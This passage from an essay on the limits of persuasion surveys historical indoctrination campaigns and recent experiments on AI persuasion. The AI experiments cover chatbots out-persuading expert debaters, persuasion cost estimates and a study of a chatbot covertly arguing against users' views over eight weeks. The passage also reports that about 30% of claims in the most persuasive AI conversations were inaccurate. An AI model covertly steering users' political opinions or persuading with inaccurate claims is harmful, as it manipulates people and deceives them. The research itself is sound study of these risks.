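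Rubin's outcome measure is also political. He counts a city as Protestant if its authorities adopted the new religion, whatever its inhabitants privately believed. A press could therefore change a city's classification by persuading most of its citizens or only a few councillors.

Luther depended on a prince for his safety. A century earlier the Church had condemned Jan Hus, a Czech preacher with some similar views, and he was burned at the stake in 1415. When the emperor declared Luther an outlaw in 1521, Frederick, the ruler of Saxony, hid him in a castle, where he translated the New Testament into German. Luther escaped Hus's fate more because of Frederick than because of his own eloquence, though his popularity probably made him easier to protect.

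From 1555, imperial law allowed each German prince to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could emigrate. Successive rulers of the Palatinate, a state on the Rhine, changed its official religion four times between 1556 and 1583, from Catholicism to Lutheranism, then to Calvinism, back to Lutheranism and back to Calvinism. Preachers probably did not persuade the whole population each time.

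Rulers could also undo a successful movement. Much of the population of Austria and Bohemia was Protestant by 1600, but the Catholic Habsburgs banished the Protestant clergy and made everyone else choose between conversion and exile. Within a few generations both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic. In Ireland, however, most people remained Catholic despite more than two centuries of legal penalties under the English crown. The crown had too few clergy who could preach in Irish, and Catholic priests kept working in secret.

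### Did rulers lead or follow?

Arguably, this gives rulers too much credit, because they adopted movements that had already won. In November 1530, for example, the city council of Ulm asked its citizens to vote on the Reformation, guild by guild, and about 87% supported it. The council then abolished the Mass. The Mongols who conquered Iran in the thirteenth century at first followed policies hostile to Islam, but in 1295 their ruler Ghazan converted to the religion of his subjects.

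The argument is weaker for Constantine. Perhaps a tenth of the empire was Christian in 312, and probably less in the western provinces he then ruled, so he had little to gain by pleasing Christians. Christianity had to be prominent enough for an emperor to consider it, but most religions of that size never gain an emperor as a convert. The argument also fails for the princes of the Palatinate. They kept reversing one another's decisions, so they could not all have been following public opinion.

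The order of events often shows what caused a movement's success. Christianity gained its first few million members while the state was hostile or indifferent, so nearly all of them must have come through persuasion, helped by births. Persuasion and economic crisis together account for most of the Nazi vote up to November 1932, while other parties still governed. Force and law account for the Arab conquests, the German dictatorship and Austria's return to Catholicism.

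Persuasion is hardest to separate from other causes where people joined a movement that already held power. A German who joined the Nazi party in April 1933 may have been an enthusiast, a careerist or both, and membership alone does not show which. The difficulty is greatest for Islam, the largest movement on Alexander's ladder. By Bulliet's dates, five out of six of the Iraqis who eventually converted did so more than 150 years after Muhammad's death. They knew his message, but converting also freed them from a tax, and over time they had more and more Muslim neighbours.

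## What near-total control over people achieved

For years or decades, some twentieth-century governments controlled most of what people learned at school, read in the papers and heard on the radio. Some prison camps and sects controlled small groups even more closely for weeks or months. Low exposure limited many of the movements described so far, but it is very unlikely to have limited these persuaders. Their results are therefore the closest thing we have to a historical test of the upper limit of persuasion.

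### The Soviet campaign against religion

*Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese, 2004) describes how the Soviet Communist Party tried for about 70 years to replace religion with "scientific atheism". The party executed clergy and cut the number of working Orthodox churches from 54,000 in 1914 to 4,200 in 1941. Schools taught atheism in every subject, and some teachers told children to convert a relative as homework. For a time the government replaced the seven-day week with a six-day one, so that most Sundays would be workdays. It also invented secular weddings, funerals and birth ceremonies that closely imitated religious ones.

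Emelian Yaroslavsky, who ran the League of Militant Atheists, intended to secularise the whole Soviet Union by 1937. To show the League's progress, he had a question about religion added to that year's census. About 56% of people said they were believers, and officials quickly abandoned the analysis. The true share was probably higher, since 1937 was the height of Stalin's terror and believers had good reason to lie. Froese compares the 56% with nearly 100% in 1900, but the 1900 figure is too high because the tsar's laws required everyone to have a religion.

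Later figures on religious belief conflict. A Soviet survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region in the late 1960s found that only 22% were religious, while an independent estimate for the whole country in 1970 put the share at about half. In the Voronezh survey, 69% of illiterate people professed belief, but nobody with a higher education did. Education may have persuaded people to give up religion, but educated people also had the most to lose by admitting to a faith. The survey also classed 12% of people as active atheists. The same share of the whole country would be 29 million people, but the official atheist organisation had 1.8 million members.

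By the most generous estimates, fewer than a quarter of Russians were ever atheists, and Froese reports that the share fell to about 5% after communism ended. *After Atheism* (Froese, 2004) estimates that about 100 million people in the former Soviet Union have joined a religious group for the first time.

The campaign failed to convert people to atheism, but it changed more than Froese's verdict of failure implies. Zubovich reports in *Russia's Journey from Orthodoxy to Atheism, and Back Again* that about two-thirds of Russians claimed no religious affiliation in 1991, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, whereas 71% later identified as Orthodox. Froese suggests that preference falsification may explain the revival, but people could safely profess a religion by 1991. Many of those who claimed no religion then had probably lost theirs or never had one, and became Orthodox afterwards. Churchgoing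 barely recovered. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Russians who attended at least monthly rose from 2% in 1991 to 7% in 2008.

Froese blames the failure largely on the message and the people who delivered it. Propagandists told peasants to choose between prayer and the tractor, but peasants fixed crosses to their tractors and priests held thanksgiving services when new ones arrived. Lecturers knew little about religion or science and struggled with simple questions from the audience. Persecution also made the government look heartless. Yaroslavsky told Stalin that religion was like a nail that goes in deeper the harder you hit it, and Froese (2008) uses the remark in *Dreams of Secularization* to show how repression could inspire belief. Freeze (2012) argues in *Subversive Atheism* that early Soviet policy even made a religious upsurge possible in the 1920s.

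Believers also kept reaching one another through personal ties. Protestant groups disguised Sunday schools as birthday parties and had their best preachers speak at funerals, where unbelieving relatives would have to listen.

If Froese is right, we can learn little from the Soviet case about the upper limits of persuasion, because persuasion was the weakest part of the campaign. A government with the same schools and newspapers but better arguments might have won more people over. But East Germany's communist government had much more success with roughly the same arguments.

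### Why East Germany stayed secular

In 1950 about nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church, and by 1989 only about three in ten did. The communist government's most effective tool was the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony for 14-year-olds that competed with Protestant confirmation. Children whose families refused it could lose a place at an academic school or university. Fewer than a fifth of the age group took part in 1955, but about four-fifths did in 1959.

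Soviet officials had similar success in Estonia, which was also historically Lutheran. Froese reports that a summer celebration they introduced there in 1957 to replace confirmation grew from 36 participants in its first year to 7,000 in 1961. Over the same four years, church confirmations fell from 10,000 to 2,730, and by 1970 there were 488.

East Germany had no religious revival after 1990. In the International Social Survey Programme's 2008 survey, about 52% of people in eastern Germany said they did not believe in God, compared with about 10% in western Germany and 7% in Russia. Communist rule can't account for the whole gap with the west, because the east already had different religious traditions and weaker churchgoing before the war. Roughly three million people also left for the West before 1961, and believers may have been more likely to go. Even so, this is probably the largest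 lasting change of belief that any of these governments achieved.

It is less clear how much of the change was due to persuasion. Every family had to decide about the *Jugendweihe* when their child reached a fixed age, and the penalty for refusing was predictable. Once most of a child's classmates were taking part, refusal was also conspicuous. Parents could go along with the ceremony without believing in it, but their children then grew up with little contact with a church and had no faith to pass on. Outward conformity in one generation may therefore have been enough to produce sincere unbelief in the next.

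This doesn't explain why Russians became Orthodox again, even though their parents had also mostly stopped taking them to church. One plausible reason is that Orthodoxy offered Russians a national identity when the Soviet one collapsed, whereas East Germans got a new national identity by joining West Germany. Poland fits this explanation, because its Catholic Church represented the nation against a Soviet-backed government and remained strong through four decades of communism.

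### Growing up under the Nazis

The Nazis were in power for only twelve years, but they put great effort into indoctrinating children. Schools taught racial ideology in every subject, and 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's official training handbook were about race. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to examine what remained of this indoctrination half a century later. About 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities had answered questions about Jews on a seven-point scale. The study classified people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

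About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Among everyone born outside the 1930s, the share was 3.6%. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in the 1930s group than among everyone else. The gap narrows to 3.9 points when the 1930s group is compared only with others born before 1950.

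People born in the 1920s, who had spent longer in Nazi schools, had more hostile views of Jews on average than other Germans. The women among them were also more likely to be committed antisemites, but despite their schooling, the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. In places with more antisemitic activity under the Nazis, fewer men of that generation survived to answer the survey.

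Nazi upbringing had some effect even where there had been little local prejudice, but a much larger one where hostility to Jews was already common. Parties with an exclusively antisemitic programme had competed in German elections since the 1890s, and their vote before 1914 shows where that hostility was common. The study's estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the share of committed antisemites by about 4 points in districts where these parties had won no votes, and by about 12 points where they had won 20%.

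Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organisations, because the extra antisemitism was no greater in places with more radio sets, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because every German child went through the same schools and nobody can compare children who had more Nazi schooling with children who had less. The 1930s generation also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation at an impressionable age, and someone born in 1939 had barely started school when the war ended.

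### New textbooks in China

A change of textbooks in China allows a cleaner test of how much schools can shape beliefs. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced a new high-school politics course designed to change students' views. Provinces switched in different years, always starting with new high-school students, so students a year apart in the same province had different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared how views changed between year groups in provinces that had and had not switched.

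Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These views typically shifted by 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. The median persuasion rate across all outcomes was 8%, but it was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. The books had no significant effect on national identity, and views on protecting the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended. Students who had used the new books were less likely to own stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not clearly change.

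Only 18.6% of the students invited to the survey responded, but a follow-up on paper, with a 78% response rate, gave mostly similar results. Students might also have repeated what they had learned to say in exams. However, the results were similar among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, and trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change.

Both groups of students had studied official textbooks, so the study measures what better-designed propaganda adds when exposure is already close to complete. It had a modest additional effect on opinions that demanded little of the students, and this effect was still present one to four years after they left school.

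### Access that students did not use

The Chinese government also blocks many foreign news sites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether Beijing students would read these sites if they could. They gave a randomly selected group free software to get round the block for 18 months. The software normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

Only 55% of the students who received the software and nothing else activated it. By comparison, 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the software hardly used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. Multiplying these shares shows that less than 2% of the students with free access became regular readers.

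Another group received the same software with four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters described foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from China's, but had little effect on what the students read. Four quizzes followed, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. The students began to read the site and, after the payments stopped, still spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on it than students who had only the software. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% paid to renew it.

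These students also became more pessimistic about the economy, more critical of the government and more likely to plan on studying abroad, though no more likely to protest. On an index of all these outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The students were not hard to convince, since about 69% had said before the experiment that they did not completely trust the central government.

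A message can therefore be free and take only a minute to access and still reach almost nobody, because exposure depends on demand as well as supply. As Yang told the American Economic Association (2019), "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too." If people don't care to look, a censor can leave gaps in the barrier without much risk. An outside persuader can't directly overcome low demand with better arguments, because the people who would find them convincing never read them.

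Demand could change, however. Software worth $450 had almost no effect on news reading by itself, but adding up to $10 in prizes created a habit that continued after the prizes ended. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how valuable the uncensored news would be, and found out only by reading it. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, because such small prizes would not have overcome it. In their simulation, giving all students free access would hardly weaken censorship, but adding the encouragement would eventually inform the whole student population, partly through conversation. A student whose roommate actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too.

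The experiment probably understates demand among students as a whole because it left out the 18% of participants who already had such software, presumably the keenest readers. The simulation also assumes no government response, although the government could tighten the block if millions of students began using the software.

### Prison camps and weekend workshops

The word "brainwashing" became popular in English during the Korean War (1950–53), when captured American airmen confessed to germ warfare and newspapers reported that the Chinese could remake a prisoner's mind. Chinese and North Korean forces captured about 7,100 Americans, and around 2,700 of them died. The Chinese staff who ran most of the camps controlled the prisoners' food, medicine, mail and company for up to three years. They separated leaders from their men, held back encouraging letters, recruited informers, and made the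 men attend lectures and write self-criticisms.

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953. In *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956), he concluded that the programme produced a good deal of collaboration but very few converts. Only 21 Americans refused to go home, about one in 200 of the survivors, and most of them returned later. Even 21 may overstate the number of converts, because some of them had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment.

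Far more prisoners in the United Nations camps refused to go home. Of about 21,000 Chinese prisoners there, more than 14,000 refused to return to China, and nearly all of them went to Taiwan. Superior persuasion is unlikely to be the reason, because many had earlier served in the army of the Nationalists, who now ruled Taiwan. Anti-communist prisoners also controlled many of the compounds, where they beat and forcibly tattooed men who wanted to go home.

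In the 1970s, newspapers and worried parents made the same accusation against the Unification Church, the movement whose first American converts Lofland and Stark had studied. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls testing the accusation by following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. 90% did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years.

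*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, describes the Unification Church's workshops. Hosts smothered guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the Church. About 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

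The psychiatrist Marc Galanter had found a similar pattern among 104 workshop guests in the United States. About 30 stayed on after the first weekend, nine joined, and six were still members some months later. All the guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group, so the rates for the general public would be far lower.

### The brainwashing debate

The strong form of the brainwashing thesis is that a group can use psychological techniques to override almost anyone's will, and that its victims can't leave without outside help. Most scholars of religion reject this. Barker's results count against both claims, because nearly everyone resisted the techniques and most of those who didn't soon left. She is now finding that a large majority of the first people to grow up in the Church have also left. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report supporting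 the thesis, saying that the report lacked scientific rigour, but it took no position on whether the thesis was true.

Critics of Barker reply that 4% is a remarkable success rate for a weekend. Only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when invited, and they went home to their families and jobs afterwards, whereas the Church's recruits gave up theirs. The Church's recruits did make a deeper commitment, but this compares a stadium crowd with people who had volunteered for a residential course. Religious orders and other groups that ask for full-time commitment and hold introductory weekends would be a better comparison.

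Other defenders have changed the claim. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in the 1990s that brainwashing explains how some groups keep members rather than how they recruit them. On this view, long, intense pressure makes leaving so painful that people stay even when they want to go. The high departure rate suggests that the Unification Church mostly lacked this power, but some of those who remained may have felt trapped. Trapped members are hard to tell from contented ones, since both stay and both may say they are happy.

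The moderates on each side disagree less than their labels suggest. Barker thought converts were probably neither under complete control nor entirely free of outside pressure, but much nearer to rational choice. Deception also played some part. Sexton reports that 18% of American members did not realise they were joining Moon's Church until after they had joined.

### Children, adults and lasting change

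| Case | Control | Size of the change | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atheism | Whole population, about 70 years | Under a quarter became atheists; churchgoing collapsed | Atheists fell to about 5%; most Russians now call themselves Orthodox, but few attend |
| East Germany | Whole population, about 40 years | Church membership fell from about 90% to 30% | No revival |
| Nazi upbringing | Children, up to 12 years | 5.8 points more committed antisemites among those born in the 1930s | Still visible 50 to 60 years later |
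| New Chinese textbooks | High-school students, three years | Median persuasion rate of 8% | Still visible after one to four years |
| Korean War camps | American prisoners, up to three years | About 0.5% of survivors refused to go home | Most of them returned |
| Unification Church workshops | Volunteers, days to weeks | About 10% joined | 4% were full-time members after two years |

The national campaigns reached enormous numbers of people, but most of the change was fairly shallow, such as no longer going to church or giving a different answer in a survey. The camps and workshops aimed for much deeper change, but kept only a small share of people even with close control over a few thousand. No case in the table combines great reach with great depth, although Nazi schooling and Soviet atheism did produce some fanatics whom these measures can't count separately.

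Ending a practice also seems to have been easier than establishing a new belief system. The Soviet and East German governments emptied the churches, but few Russians became convinced atheists, and East Germans did not hold on to communism after 1989. People can give up a religion by doing nothing, especially if they were never very attached to it.

The best evidence that children are easier to influence than adults comes from within Germany. Voigtländer and Voth found that Germans born before 1920, who were teenagers or adults throughout the Nazi dictatorship, were less antisemitic decades later than those who had been children at the time, even though both groups had the same newspapers, films and radio. The comparison is imperfect, because the older group were at least 76 by the first survey and the war had killed many of the men. But it fits the evidence from East Germany, where the government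 got its most lasting results by targeting 14-year-olds.

Starting in childhood was not enough by itself, though. Russians taught atheism from their first day at school took up religion in middle age, and most children born into the Unification Church left it. Both groups had access to other views. Soviet children often had a grandmother who prayed, and the Church's children lived among outsiders who thought their parents' beliefs very strange. By contrast, a German child in a town that had voted for antisemites since the 1890s was more likely to hear the same views at home and at school.

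## What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

The prison camps and the Unification Church's workshops held people's attention by controlling where they were. Researchers who study AI persuasion usually pay participants for their attention, so their results mostly measure acceptance, the second of Zaller's two steps. AI systems have become very good at getting people to accept a message.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

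*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting data. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

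The best human persuader in each expert group won £1,000, and the debaters also earned more per conversation the closer they came to matching the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

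| Human persuaders | Change in attitude they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems were about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters and 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the highest was four points below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the human groups.

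These points measure distance on a scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has changed sides but may not care much either way. The debaters had also picked policies they expected to argue well, which probably made everyone's effects larger than they would be on a topic like abortion. The experiments didn't include politicians, experienced salespeople, or anyone speaking face to face. Within those limits, AI systems already meet the definition of a superhuman persuader.

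### Why speed and length mattered

An elite debater's average reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds to write. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and responded in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to human length and speed, about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. These systems lost their lead and had practically the same effect as the best human group, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

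That human group consisted of 43 of the debaters, who had returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

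The most likely explanation for the AI's lead is that it fits more claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The restriction lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by almost 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation by only six or seven. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no clear advantage.

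This result doesn't explain why more claims persuade. Listeners may add the claims up, or take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or one of the 37 may happen to be the argument that persuades them. The restriction also changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. And the chat software put the humans at some disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply.

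An earlier, larger study pointed to the same mechanism. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. They told the models to use one of eight strategies. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models that were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a method that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

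Tailoring the message to the listener added surprisingly little, on average 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party. Mowshowitz's argument for superhuman persuasion depends partly on a system that reads each listener and adapts. The part of that idea tested so far seems to account for about a twentieth of the effect. A chatbot that had known someone for years might do better. Conversation helped much more than personal data. Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

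Models initially trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, so later training could matter more. When the researchers combined the best model, instructions and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start.

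About 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded, because a model explicitly instructed to make things up was no more persuasive. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied.

However, it is still uncertain whether giving more information makes AI more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction to rely on facts. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude models slightly more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11. Across 4,790 conversations, persuasion was unrelated to heavier use of sources and numbers and most strongly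 related to suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems to be changing their mind. Their analysis also used ratings of how prominent the evidence was, not a count of claims, so its results conflict less directly with results based on claim counts than they appear to.

### Signatures and small change

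In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 participants to test whether AI could get people to act, rather than just change their stated views. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between an AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour, so an AI that is good at changing people's views is not necessarily good at getting them to act.

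In the fourth experiment of the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

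The money was real, but it was a windfall participants had received minutes earlier. In its seven years of fundraising for Save the Children, the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. An AI might beat canvassers at that kind of fundraising too, but this experiment didn't test it, and it provides even less evidence about whether an AI could persuade people to give up their evenings or savings, as a demanding movement does. The canvassers were also typing to strangers in a chat window, which is not how they usually work.

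### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

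The AI therefore kept its lead, but the lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The AI retained 14% of its original effect, while the humans retained 5%. One might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster, because a flood of rapid claims leaves little time to think of objections, and opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last.

Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The chatbot tested by Chen and colleagues kept more than half of its effect for five weeks. The studies covered different issues and asked different questions, so these figures don't form a single curve, but they all measure the remaining effect of one conversation. An effect that fades within months may be enough for a campaign that reaches people the week before an election,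 but it would be a problem for a movement.

### What it costs to persuade someone

Chatbots appeared cheaper than advertising in the 2025 cost study, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100. Those figures depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues calculated them. They started from the effect that remained after roughly a month in their first experiment, where both the chatbot and the teacher's video still raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points.

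They then tested how much it costs to get someone to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and got 55 conversations. Running the model added five cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68 each. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, each changed mind costs $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting from a paid survey panel lowered it to $48. Advertising made up almost 99% of the cost in the first test, so a model that was free to run would have saved a dollar per persuaded voter.

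Chen and colleagues assumed that a campaign would show the video as a YouTube advertisement at five cents a view. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often achieve very little and experts tend to be overconfident. At 1%, the advertisement would persuade one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

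With the median answer of 14%, advertising's cost would be about $7, far less than the chatbot's. The pooled estimate from campaign experiments, one voter in 800, falls between these two assumptions, although it concerns other kinds of contact. The chatbot's figure is right only if it works as well outside the survey as in it. Chen and colleagues doubted this, because people who came through the Meta advertisements engaged less with the chatbot than the paid panel did. The study is good evidence that getting people's attention is the main expense, but weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

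The comparison of scale depends on the same assumption. The survey panel had about 110,000 American users, enough to persuade 5,500 voters. Showing the Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would have persuaded an estimated 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them under the low assumption, or 294,000 under the median one.

Newer models are more persuasive. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested seven models with 19,145 participants. The chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9, but the advertisement's video failed to load, so its figure is an adjusted one from the earlier study. The chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation as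 those in 2025, so some of their gain may come from saying more, which an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds can't do.

Chen and colleagues did not recalculate the cost for these models. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version of the original study still gives $48 to $75. If the lasting effect has grown in proportion to the immediate one, the chatbot's cost would now be roughly $30 to $50. A large improvement in persuasion would have cut the cost by about a third, and nearly all of the remaining cost would still come from finding people to talk to.

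### Eight weeks of hints

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could secretly persuade people who already talk to its chatbot every day. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

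The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by one point, with a margin of error that includes zero. On a more sensitive three-question index, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one and barely detectable.

This was a weak test of repetition, because the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. Participants whose chatbot argued in favour had an average of three conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against had fewer than two. Each of these conversations included about 54 words on the subject,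 so the average participant read perhaps 100 to 160 words about basic income over eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation.

Low exposure does not fully explain why the covert argument persuaded less than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who received the covert argument, its effect was only about a fifth as large. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The difference was only about one extra mention, however, so this is little evidence of what daily argument would do.

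The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because people were surveyed immediately after it, whereas they might have seen the covert remarks weeks earlier. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was about two-fifths as large as that of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that the remarks had some effect, which faded quickly.

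A side experiment shows how much difference attention makes. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. That one task shifted opinions roughly five times as much as the eight weeks of hints about basic income, and three-fifths of the effect remained three weeks later.

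More frequent or more forceful hints would have been easier to notice. Even with hints this mild and infrequent, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it afterwards, though they used it no less during the experiment. They knew they were in a study, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

Users could also raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for late September 2026, a few weeks before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote. Politics and social issues, broadly defined, came up in almost 6%. A few per cent of all chatbot conversations is still an enormous number, but they probably come mainly from people who follow politics closely, whom Zaller found hard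 to persuade.

### Whether people would agree to talk

Many people dislike the idea of a campaign using a chatbot to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them through either a human or a chatbot. Those who read about the chatbot rated the approach just over half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future.

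But they were no less willing to take part when the campaign offered a chatbot instead of a human. Average willingness was a little below the middle of the scale in both cases. In Britain, people who normally avoid talking about politics reacted relatively well to the chatbot, perhaps because it is easier to disagree with a machine.

Nobody in this study had to have the conversation, so their answers are a poor guide to how many people would. The Meta advertisements provide better evidence. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar to talk to a chatbot, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. People's reluctance seems to come more from not wanting to spend time on politics at all than from who is asking.

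Exposure can vary far more than persuasiveness. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The AI's 1.6-fold advantage over elite debaters is large for a contest of skill, but a mediocre message that reached twice as many people would have more total effect.

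### Rivals and friends

In all these experiments, only one side tried to persuade. The control groups talked about something else or watched an unrelated video, and nobody argued the opposite case afterwards. A real campaign has opponents, who can use the same models. If an AI's advantage comes mainly from making more claims, a rival AI can make just as many for the other side, and listeners might end up better informed but with much the same opinions. The advantage would be most useful to whoever had the better system or a monopoly on the audience, as German governments had with radio.

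Opponents can also speak through people the listener knows. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the persuaders were all strangers to their listeners, and the researchers note that AI may not have the same lead over someone the listener trusts. The married student left Miss Lee's group because of his wife, although he still thought its message was probably true.

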